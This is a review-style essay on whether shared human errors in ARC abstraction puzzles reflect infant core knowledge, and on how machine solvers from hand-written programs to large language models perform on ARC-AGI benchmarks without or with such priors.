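Ahn and colleagues infer that people share inductive biases, and that the kind of knowledge core knowledge theory describes may influence how they generalise. They also state that CogARC "does not directly measure these systems". The errors are good evidence that people share biases, but whether they also support a role for core knowledge depends on what those biases are.

The infant object system is a poor explanation for the errors in the counting puzzle. *From Priors to Predictions* (Do, Ahn and colleagues, 2025) interprets both errors as the mistaken assumption that only colour matters. Young infants make little use of colour when they divide a scene into objects, so the adult tendency to sort by colour probably develops later. However, the object system might explain why people treated connected tiles as units.

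Shared errors reflect limits of attention and memory as well as prior assumptions. Ahn and colleagues note that some of the rules people seemed to follow did not fit all the examples. Even a strong prior cannot justify a rule that contradicts an example, so people who chose such a rule must have overlooked the example, forgotten it or treated it as an exception.

Some people who give the same wrong answer may simply have given up. In H-ARC, about one wrong answer in ten was a copy of a grid already on the screen, usually the one the person was supposed to change. Moskvichev and colleagues found copied and blank grids among the errors in ConceptARC, along with careless slips and near misses in which the person had clearly understood the idea. Under CogARC's definition, five unedited copies of the same grid would count as a common error.

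Ahn and colleagues also cite a finding from H-ARC that people's errors converge more on easier puzzles. LeGris and colleagues measured this as:

error divergence = number of different wrong grids / number of all submitted grids

Divergence was much lower on puzzles that more people solved, with correlations of −0.81 and −0.88 for the two sets. But much of this relationship comes from the formula, which divides the number of different wrong answers by the number of all answers, so right answers lower the score. If ten people each answer an easy puzzle and nine are right, the divergence is 1/10, or 0.1. If eight of ten are wrong on a hard puzzle but give only two different wrong answers, the divergence is 2/10, or 0.2. The hard puzzle gets the higher score even though its errors agree far more. Dividing by the number of wrong answers submitted would give 1 for the easy puzzle and 0.25 for the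 hard one. The pinwheel result does not have this problem, because it counts identical errors directly.

### How people describe the rules

The rules people write down for puzzles show which ideas they use, or at least which ones they can put into words. In *Fast and flexible*, Johnson, Vong and colleagues (2021) gave 95 adults ten puzzles each from a set of 40 and asked them to describe each rule in writing. People solved 83.8% of the puzzles on average. Of the nine classes of words in successful solvers' descriptions, colour words were the most frequent, followed by words for objects and for geometry. People used the widest variety of words for geometry and for changes such as "extend" or "copy".

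Counting object words is an unreliable way to measure object-based thinking, because the most frequent one, "squares", can also mean the cells of the grid. The drawings are better evidence. In one puzzle, solvers had to line up a red and a yellow shape with a blue one. They took different routes to the answer, but many passed through the same intermediate stages, in which one whole shape was already in place. Even wrong answers usually had the right shapes and colours, with only part of the alignment wrong. Solvers treated each shape as something that stays in one piece when it moves, as the principle of cohesion would suggest.

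Some descriptions drew on ideas that no infant has. People mentioned "tetris" and a "vessel", and a few called a tile beside a box its "tail". Johnson and colleagues conclude that core priors are only part of the explanation, and that people also use their existing concepts.

Acquaviva, Pu and colleagues (2021), in *Communicating Natural Programs to Humans and Machines*, tested whether people can convey a puzzle's rule in words alone. Their dataset, LARC, comes from a game that 323 adults played. A "describer" studied a puzzle's examples and wrote instructions, and a "builder" tried to produce the answer from the instructions and a new grid, without seeing the examples. For 354 of 400 puzzles (88%), at least one set of instructions led a builder to the right answer. Builders succeeded only about half the time overall, so the 88% reflects the best instructions, not typical ones.

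Acquaviva and colleagues labelled 532 phrases from the successful instructions. About half referred to objects, and three quarters of those described where things were in relation to each other. Only 5% of the operations on objects were physical interactions, such as one thing bumping into another. Most were changes to a picture, which are easier to show in a pair of still grids. The principle of contact, though among the best-supported parts of the infant object system, plays little part in the rules people describe. LARC's builders had to understand whatever ideas the describers chose, and the successful instructions contained 642 different words, a much larger stock of ideas than four short lists of priors.

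Solvers usually find the rule that the designer had in mind. Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, analysed the rule descriptions that people gave in the ConceptARC study. People solved 73% of the puzzles on the first attempt, and about 7% of their correct answers came with a description of a wrong or unintended rule. For another 19% or so, the description was missing or too unclear to judge. The experimenters had not collected descriptions for wrong answers.

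This agreement shows that adult solvers share the intuitions of adult designers. Moskvichev and colleagues built the puzzles from their own sense of which human concepts are core, as Chollet had done for ARC. Beger and colleagues also counted how often descriptions contained object words, mainly to compare people with AI models. Their list includes "triangle" and "polygon", which people learn at school. According to Beger and colleagues, the H-ARC team later trained a program to recognise puzzles from people's descriptions and found that people used the expected ideas about objects, geometry and number. This also shows that the ideas are common among adults, but not when adults acquired them.

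### A model that starts with the wrong assumptions

Do and colleagues tested whether mistaken priors could produce the errors that people make. They represented each grid as a graph, a set of points (nodes) with lines (edges) joining some of them. Each node stands for whatever the solver treats as one thing, such as a single tile, a connected region or all the tiles of one colour, and the edges stand for the relationships the solver considers. The graph is a prior in a looser sense than in Bayes' rule, because it limits which rules the model can easily learn but doesn't give each rule a probability.

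Next, a neural network that passes information along the edges learned from a puzzle's examples and produced an answer for the new grid. The table shows the results for three puzzles.

| Puzzle | Assumed graph | Network's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Turn small groups green | Regions with a colour and a size, no edges | Correct |
| Turn small groups green | Regions with a colour only | Never correct; often one of the two common human errors |
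| Complete the pinwheel | Every tile joined to every other tile | Correct |
| Complete the pinwheel | Tiles joined only to neighbours in their row or column | A common human error, a mirror image instead of a rotation |
| Fill in enclosed areas | Only the black tiles inside a green border | Correct in one case; part of the area left unfilled in another |

In the first puzzle, the network learned the correct rule from four examples when the graph included the size of each region, but could not learn it without the sizes. Someone who sees only coloured regions and never thinks of counting the tiles would also fail.

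The network matches people less closely in other respects. People's most common error in that puzzle was to recolour only the blue regions, but the network made this error less often than the other one. In the last puzzle, the same graph led to both right and wrong answers, so the answers depended on what the network learned as well as on the prior. When Do and colleagues used one simple graph of neighbouring tiles for all 75 puzzles, the network solved nine.

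For the pinwheel and the enclosed areas, Do and colleagues used a search program that tried many graphs and kept those that brought the network's answer closest to a particular human answer. The network trained only on the puzzle's examples, but the search used the human answer, so the model explains errors after the fact rather than predicting them. Do and colleagues accept that several priors can lead to the same answer, so an answer alone cannot reveal the prior behind it. They suggest looking for a single graph that explains one person's successes and failures across many puzzles. A graph fitted to half of someone's answers could then be tested on whether it predicts the other half.

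Even a successful prediction would not show where a prior came from. The network needed regions with a colour and a size, but an adult could have learned to see grids this way from drawings, maps or games.

### Removing the cues from a video game

The closest thing to a causal test uses a video game rather than a puzzle. Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, built a game in which the player climbs ladders, avoids spikes and a pink enemy, picks up a key and reaches a door. Players were not told the goal. The researchers then redrew the game to hide particular cues, keeping the layout and the shortest route the same. A different group of 120 people played each version.

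| Version | Average time (minutes) | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Ladders that need an unusual sequence of keys | 3.6 | 6 |
| Plain coloured blocks in place of recognisable things | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Platforms and ladders camouflaged | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| Misleading pictures, such as coins for enemies | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| Platforms and ladders camouflaged and all different | 7.6 | 14.8 |
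| Plain blocks hidden among decoy blocks | 7.7 | 20.2 |
| All these object cues hidden | About 20 | About 40 |

Prior knowledge helped players. In the original game, nearly everyone fetched the key before going to the door. When the key and door were both plain blocks, only 42 of the 120 players reached the key first. In the hardest version, people moved around almost at random, and so many gave up that the researchers had to raise the pay.

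Dubey and colleagues checked whether the redrawn games were simply harder to see by testing a learning program that starts with no knowledge of keys or ladders on a smaller game that it could finish. The program took about as long as with the original version when they hid the meaning of objects, the objects themselves or the look of the platforms. It needed nearly twice as many moves when similar things no longer looked alike. That version may therefore have been harder for reasons other than lost knowledge, although they point out that the program's design already assumes that similar patterns mean similar things.

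Dubey and colleagues also argue that the earlier infants acquire a kind of knowledge, the more it matters in the game. Infants have some notion of objects by about two months and group things by similarity at three to five months. They cannot quickly recognise objects or tell a safe step from a cliff until about 18 months or later. As the table shows, hiding objects among decoys and making similar things look different slowed players more than removing meanings or camouflaging platforms.

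However, the researchers made the slowest versions by adding a change to a version that was already harder. The decoys hid blocks that had already lost their meaning, and the platforms that all looked different were already in camouflage. Each change is easier to judge against the version it started from:

- Removing meanings: from 1.8 to 4.3 minutes, or 2.4 times as long.
- Camouflaging platforms: from 1.8 to 4.7 minutes, or 2.6 times as long.
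- Adding decoys: from 4.3 to 7.7 minutes, or 1.8 times as long.
- Removing similarity: from 4.7 to 7.6 minutes, or 1.6 times as long.

By this measure, the knowledge that infants acquire later mattered more. But the four changes added similar amounts of time (2.5, 2.9, 3.4 and 2.9 minutes), so the ranking depends on the method of comparison and gives little support to the idea that early knowledge matters most.

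The object cue in the game also differs from the infant principles. The decoys made it harder to use the idea that a distinct thing is worth visiting, but they did not change whether things hold together, persist out of sight or move on contact. Players took about three minutes when Dubey and colleagues turned the game on its side, so that things fell sideways, and about the same when the arrow keys worked in reverse. Young infants do not seem to expect unsupported objects to fall, and people have to learn what arrow keys do. A slowdown therefore shows that people were relying on some knowledge, but that knowledge may be entirely learned.

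In a final, simpler game, 30 people controlled a robot that shared the screen with a princess. They went straight to the princess, which ended the game, and missed rewards hidden elsewhere. A program that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward. The players made the same mistake because they shared a bias, but that bias must have come from stories and other games.

### Where could the shared biases come from?

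The people in these studies had much more in common than core knowledge. The online participants in CogARC had an average of 15.3 years of education, and 98% were native speakers of English. Moskvichev and colleagues recruited only from the United States and the United Kingdom. Every study used a computer screen and tested adults. Shared errors are therefore about as likely if the biases come from school as if they come from infancy. Suppose that the probability of seeing them is 0.9 if the biases come from core knowledge and 0.85 if they come from school. For someone who thought the two explanations equally likely beforehand:

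P(core knowledge | shared errors) = 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.85) ≈ 0.51

The same errors would be more informative if they came from people with little schooling. If the probability of seeing the errors in such a group were still 0.9 under core knowledge but only 0.3 under schooling, the probability that core knowledge explains them would rise to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.3), or 0.75. These numbers are made up, but they show why testing different people matters more than testing more of the same people. Young children would also be informative, since they should have the core systems but have had few lessons.

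The Mundurucu, many of whom had little schooling, had trouble with reflections. In the study by Johnson and colleagues, American internet workers also tended to find puzzles with rotations, flips or logic the hardest, and simple colour changes easier. Neither result suggests that people start with a strong core prior for transforming shapes. The common error in the pinwheel puzzle was a mirror image, and people could have learned to expect mirror symmetry from faces, buildings or school drawings.

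Language could also guide the search for a rule. Johnson and colleagues found that people did worse on puzzles whose rules took longer to describe, with a correlation of −0.50. They suggest that people may use ordinary language to come up with possible rules. LeGris and colleagues suspect that some operations are hard to infer because they are hard to name. But a complicated rule takes more words to describe whether or not people think in words, so the correlation doesn't show that they do. LARC shows that people can pass rules on in words, but not that they find them that way. A better test would compare people who repeat speech aloud while solving puzzles, as in the experiments with the blue wall, with people who tap a rhythm.

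General reasoning could explain several of the results without core knowledge. Someone who prefers simple rules would try "blue turns green" before a rule that involves both connected groups and counting, and might stop there without checking every example. This would explain why many people make the same error and why complex rules are harder. But core knowledge could also work together with this preference, since it may affect which rules seem simple.

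The ARC studies make some explanations unlikely. Random guessing cannot explain why so many people submit identical grids, and practice during the session cannot explain biases present from the start. Grid size and the number of colours do not explain which puzzles are hard. These findings do not distinguish core knowledge from schooling, language or general reasoning, because all four would shape people's thinking before they saw a puzzle.

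The signature limits of the infant systems could help show whether people rely on core knowledge to solve these puzzles, and testing for them may not require new participants. Ahn and colleagues and LeGris and colleagues have released their data, including each step people took while drawing their answers. These records could show whether, among equally complex puzzles, success drops sharply once a rule involves more than three or four separate objects. Only a sharp drop would be informative, because the grid stays on the screen and people can look back at the objects instead of remembering them.

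## Can a machine solve the same puzzles without these priors?

Adults bring core knowledge, schooling and language to a puzzle, so it is hard to tell how much each contributes. Designers control much of what a machine starts with, so they can build in a system for objects or leave it out, and compare the results.

If a machine solves the puzzles without built-in core knowledge, the task does not require it. If a machine has that knowledge and still fails, the knowledge is not enough. A machine that succeeds may also work quite differently from a person, which its mistakes and explanations can reveal. None of this settles how people solve the puzzles, because they may use core knowledge even if the task can be done without it.

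### Scores from 2020 to 2026

The winner of the first public ARC competition, in 2020, solved about 20% of the private puzzles by trying huge numbers of combinations of hand-written operations. The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, has since released two harder versions of the original set, which is now known as ARC-AGI-1. ARC-AGI-2 keeps the grids but requires longer chains of steps, and people need about five minutes per puzzle instead of 30 seconds. ARC-AGI-3 consists of small games on a 64-by-64 grid. Players get no instructions, so they have to find out what the controls do and how to win.

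The early figures in the table come from the foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The later figures for ARC-AGI-1 come from *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues, 2026), and those for the other two benchmarks come from *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026).

| Version | Early result | Result in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | About 20% (competition winner, 2020) | Over 96% (Gemini 3 Deep Think) |
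| ARC-AGI-2 | 24% (competition winner, 2025) | 91.25% (competition winner) |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Under 1% (leading models, March 2026) | 81.2% (Claude Fable 5.2, standard setup); 100% (GPT-6.2 Astra, adapted setup) |

An ARC-AGI-3 score reflects how few moves a system needs compared with people, and it depends heavily on the test setup. Between moves, a model in the standard setup keeps only the notes it chooses to write. In the adapted setup, it also keeps its hidden reasoning. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% in the standard setup. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* reports that similar changes raised an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games, and estimates that the average human tester scored 48%. The adapted setup gives a model better memory but no information about objects or goals, so its scores are still relevant to the question about priors.

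ARC-AGI-3's designers say its games require only core knowledge, but their list of priors differs from Spelke's. It includes gravity and momentum, which young infants do not seem to expect, and leaves out number.

### Operations that designers write by hand

The most direct way to give a machine core knowledge is to write it into the program. *Ceci n'est pas une pipe* (Favole, Squillero and colleagues, 2026) describes a solver with no neural network and no training on text or images. One part divides the grid into objects, another selects and changes objects, and a third redraws the grid. The solver starts with simple programs, keeps those whose answers come closest to the examples, and then alters and recombines them. Closeness depends partly on whether the right objects are present, with the right shapes and colours.

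In one puzzle, coloured dots have to move to a grey bar and turn grey. The solver found a two-rule program that slides everything except the largest object towards the largest until something blocks it, then colours everything grey. This is close to the principle of contact.

With two attempts per puzzle, the solver solved 110 of the 400 public evaluation puzzles in ARC-AGI-1, but only 3 of 120 in ARC-AGI-2. Among programs that reproduced every example in a training puzzle, 95% of those with one rule also gave the right answer for the new grid, compared with 47% of those with four or more rules. Longer programs can fit a few examples by accident in many more ways, although Favole and colleagues note that harder puzzles also need longer programs.

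Hand-written knowledge of objects and shapes is therefore not enough for ARC. One failure involved a colour legend, which the solver had no way to represent. Favole and colleagues used ConceptARC to find missing abilities, and the operations they added raised the solver's score there from 36.9% to 99.4%. Its score on the ARC-AGI-2 evaluation puzzles did not change. The final solver had 55 kinds of action, including completing symmetries and regular patterns, which goes well beyond an infant's knowledge.

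### Agents that expect objects and goals

Built-in knowledge has worked better in video games. *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning* (Tsividis, Loula and colleagues, 2021) presents EMPA, an agent designed to help explain how people learn a new game in minutes. EMPA starts with the assumptions that a game contains kinds of objects, that some of them pursue goals, and that things happen when two objects touch, but it must learn the particular rules. A game with ten kinds of object could have more than 3.6 × 10³⁷ different sets of rules, and EMPA uses Bayes' rule to find the set that best explains its observations.

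To learn the rules, EMPA also brings together kinds of objects that it has not yet seen touch each other, because those events are the most informative. It then plans by simulating the game with its current best guess of the rules.

Tsividis and colleagues compared EMPA with 300 people on 90 games, using this measure of learning efficiency:

efficiency = (levels completed / levels in game) × (levels completed / steps taken)

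A player who completes four of five levels in 800 steps has an efficiency score of 4/5 × 4/800 = 0.004. EMPA's efficiency was between a tenth and ten times that of people on 79 of the 90 games. A standard neural network that learned by trial and error, with no knowledge of objects, was less than a hundredth as efficient as people on 67 games. When the researchers replaced EMPA's purposeful exploration with mostly random moves, EMPA failed badly on games that required a sequence of steps before any reward.

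These results show that assumptions about objects, contact and goals can be enough for learning simple games at a human pace. However, EMPA had two large advantages. It received a list of the objects and their positions, so it never had to work out what counted as an object. It also described rules in the same language the designers had used to write the games, so its priors already matched the games.

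The network differed from EMPA in many ways besides its priors. A better test is to vary the amount of core knowledge given to the same kind of agent. *Possible Principles for Aligned Structure Learning Agents* (Da Costa, Gavenčiak and colleagues, 2024) reports that follow-up versions of such agents learned in a more human-like way with core knowledge than without it. It also cites *AXIOM* (2025), which describes an agent with a small set of assumptions about objects and their interactions that learned arcade-style games within 10,000 steps.

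### Describing the objects to a language model

A large language model is a neural network trained on huge amounts of text, so it has some knowledge of objects before it sees a puzzle. In *From Reasoning to Generalization*, Lei, Ehinger and colleagues (2025) tested whether stating that knowledge explicitly helps. Their method, KAAR, first tells the model which objects a grid contains and where they are. It then adds their shapes, relations and numbers, and finally prompts the model to consider which kinds of change might be involved, such as movement or recolouring. After each stage, the model writes programs until one reproduces all the examples or it runs out of attempts.

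The table shows the share of the 400 public evaluation puzzles in ARC-AGI-1 that each model solved.

| Model | Grids only | With KAAR |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-o3-mini | 30.75% | 35.00% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 16.75% | 21.75% |
| QwQ-32B | 14.25% | 21.00% |
| DeepSeek-R1-70B | 7.75% | 12.75% |

The descriptions helped every model, and they helped QwQ-32B most with puzzles about movement. But KAAR tries several ways of dividing a grid into objects and seems to allow a full set of attempts for each, so some of the gain may come from extra attempts. In 2023, Yudong Xu and colleagues found a larger effect with an older model, GPT-4, which solved nearly twice as many easy ARC puzzles when another program first listed the objects.

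Lei and colleagues also read the programs that gave correct answers. In one puzzle, the objects all move down by one square. Given only the grids, GPT-o3-mini wrote a program that moved every row down by one and filled the top row with empty squares. With KAAR, it wrote one that found each connected object and moved it. Both programs are right, but they would give different answers if one object had to stay where it was. The first program doesn't represent objects, so a solver can get some puzzles right without representing them.

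### Small networks trained on puzzles

Language models learn from people's descriptions of the world, so it is hard to say what they already know about objects before they see a puzzle. Small networks that learn only from puzzles avoid this problem, and ARC Prize gave awards for two of them in 2025.

CompressARC, by Isaac Liao and a colleague, has only 76,000 adjustable numbers, or parameters, and trains on nothing except the puzzle it is trying to solve. It looks for the shortest complete description of the puzzle:

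total length = length of the rule + length of the corrections it needs

Suppose one rule takes 40 bits to describe and reproduces the examples exactly, while another takes 25 bits but needs 30 more to correct its mistakes. The first rule is preferred because its total is shorter, at 40 bits rather than 55. This preference for short descriptions works on any kind of data and involves no principle about objects. CompressARC solved between 20% and 34% of the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, depending on the set, and about 4% of ARC-AGI-2.

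Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau's Tiny Recursive Model has about seven million parameters and improves its answer in repeated passes. It scored about 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2. Faisal reports that a newer 76-million-parameter model, also trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2.

These systems are the best evidence that a machine can solve a substantial share of the puzzles without built-in core knowledge, though their designers did supply some knowledge. Liao built CompressARC to treat rotated, mirrored and recoloured versions of a puzzle alike. Jolicoeur-Martineau trained her network on rotated, mirrored and recoloured copies of each puzzle. A grid has eight orientations, and if black stays fixed, the other nine colours can be rearranged in 9! (362,880) ways, so one puzzle has up to about 2.9 million versions. Training on many of them teaches a network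 that rules rarely depend on a particular direction or colour, which is part of the geometrical knowledge on Chollet's list.

The puzzles are another source of priors. People wrote them with objects, symmetry and counting in mind, so a network that trains on hundreds of them can learn what kinds of rules they tend to use. CompressARC cannot learn this way because it works on one puzzle at a time. It also scores lower than such networks.

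### Large models and borrowed priors

Large models trained on human text and images have the highest scores. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that, in the adapted setup, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer moves than the typical successful human tester on 96% of levels. The model kept notes in its own shorthand on objects, their positions and the rules governing them, so it was using a representation of objects that nobody had written into it. This is strong evidence that core knowledge does not have to be built in, but it does not show that a solver can manage these games without any concept of an object.

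The model could have learned the concept from people. Human writing often mentions things that fall, block the way or turn up where someone left them, so a model trained on it may acquire human priors. Networks trained on video alone also learned to expect objects to persist, so human text is not the only possible source.

Large models may also have learned from ARC puzzles. The ARC Prize Foundation noticed that Gemini 3 Deep Think, given grids of plain digits, referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta. These are ARC's colour codes, but the instructions had not mentioned ARC or its colours. The foundation thinks leading models have trained on large numbers of ARC-like puzzles, whether or not their developers intended it.

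Beger and colleagues tested for this in a preliminary experiment by replacing the ten digits with symbols such as "?" and "&". The rules stayed the same, but GPT-5.2's average score fell from 79% to 65% on ARC-AGI-1 and from 23% to 15% on ARC-AGI-2. Familiarity with ARC's digits would explain the drop, though rows of punctuation may also be harder for a model to process. The model still solved most of the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles with the symbols, so familiarity with the digits accounts for only part of its success. Familiarity is also a poor explanation for the ARC-AGI-3 scores, because the designers required each game to differ from existing games and from one another.

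### The same answer from a different rule

If large models have absorbed human priors, they should find the rules that people find. Beger and colleagues tested this with the 480 test grids of ConceptARC. They asked three reasoning models from 2025 for both an answer and the rule behind it, and judged whether each rule was the one the puzzle's designer intended. The models received the grids either as text, with a digit for each colour, or as images, the format people had seen. The models could also write and run code. The figures are for first attempts.

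| Solver | Correct answers, text | Correct answers, images | Intended rule, images | Correct answers with an unintended or wrong rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | 29.2% | 40.0% | 27% (text) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | 6.9% | 14.4% | 19% (text) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | 5.8% | 23.5% | 28% (text) |
| People | Not tested | 73% | Not known | 7% (images) |

When the puzzles were given as text, o3 was slightly more accurate than people but much more likely to reach the right answer by an unintended rule. One puzzle required picking out the colour in the middle of a row. Claude's rule was to find the digits that appeared least often and return the second smallest. This fitted the examples and gave the right answer, but it depended on which digit stood for which colour. Leaving out people's missing or unclear descriptions raises their figure for unintended rules from 7% to about 9%,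 still well below the models'.

With images, the models stated the intended rule more often than they produced the right grid. For example, they had trouble working out a grid's size from a picture. Their scores therefore understate how well they understood the rules when given images and overstate it when given text.

The puzzles that were hard for the models also differed from those that were hard for people. When the puzzles were given as text, all three models did better than people on those about counting, getting between 77% and 87% right compared with 61% for people. On puzzles about removing stray marks from a pattern, people got 89% right and none of the models reached 50%. Beger and colleagues think that the models have trouble writing out large, complicated grids, so this gap may have little to do with priors.

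People's descriptions referred to objects more often, while the models' descriptions referred more often to cells, rows and numbers. Counting "square" as an object word may exaggerate this difference.

The models in this comparison are now well behind the leading ones, whose rules may be closer to people's. The difference in format also matters, because people given rows of digits instead of coloured pictures might look for patterns in the numbers too. Nobody has tested this.
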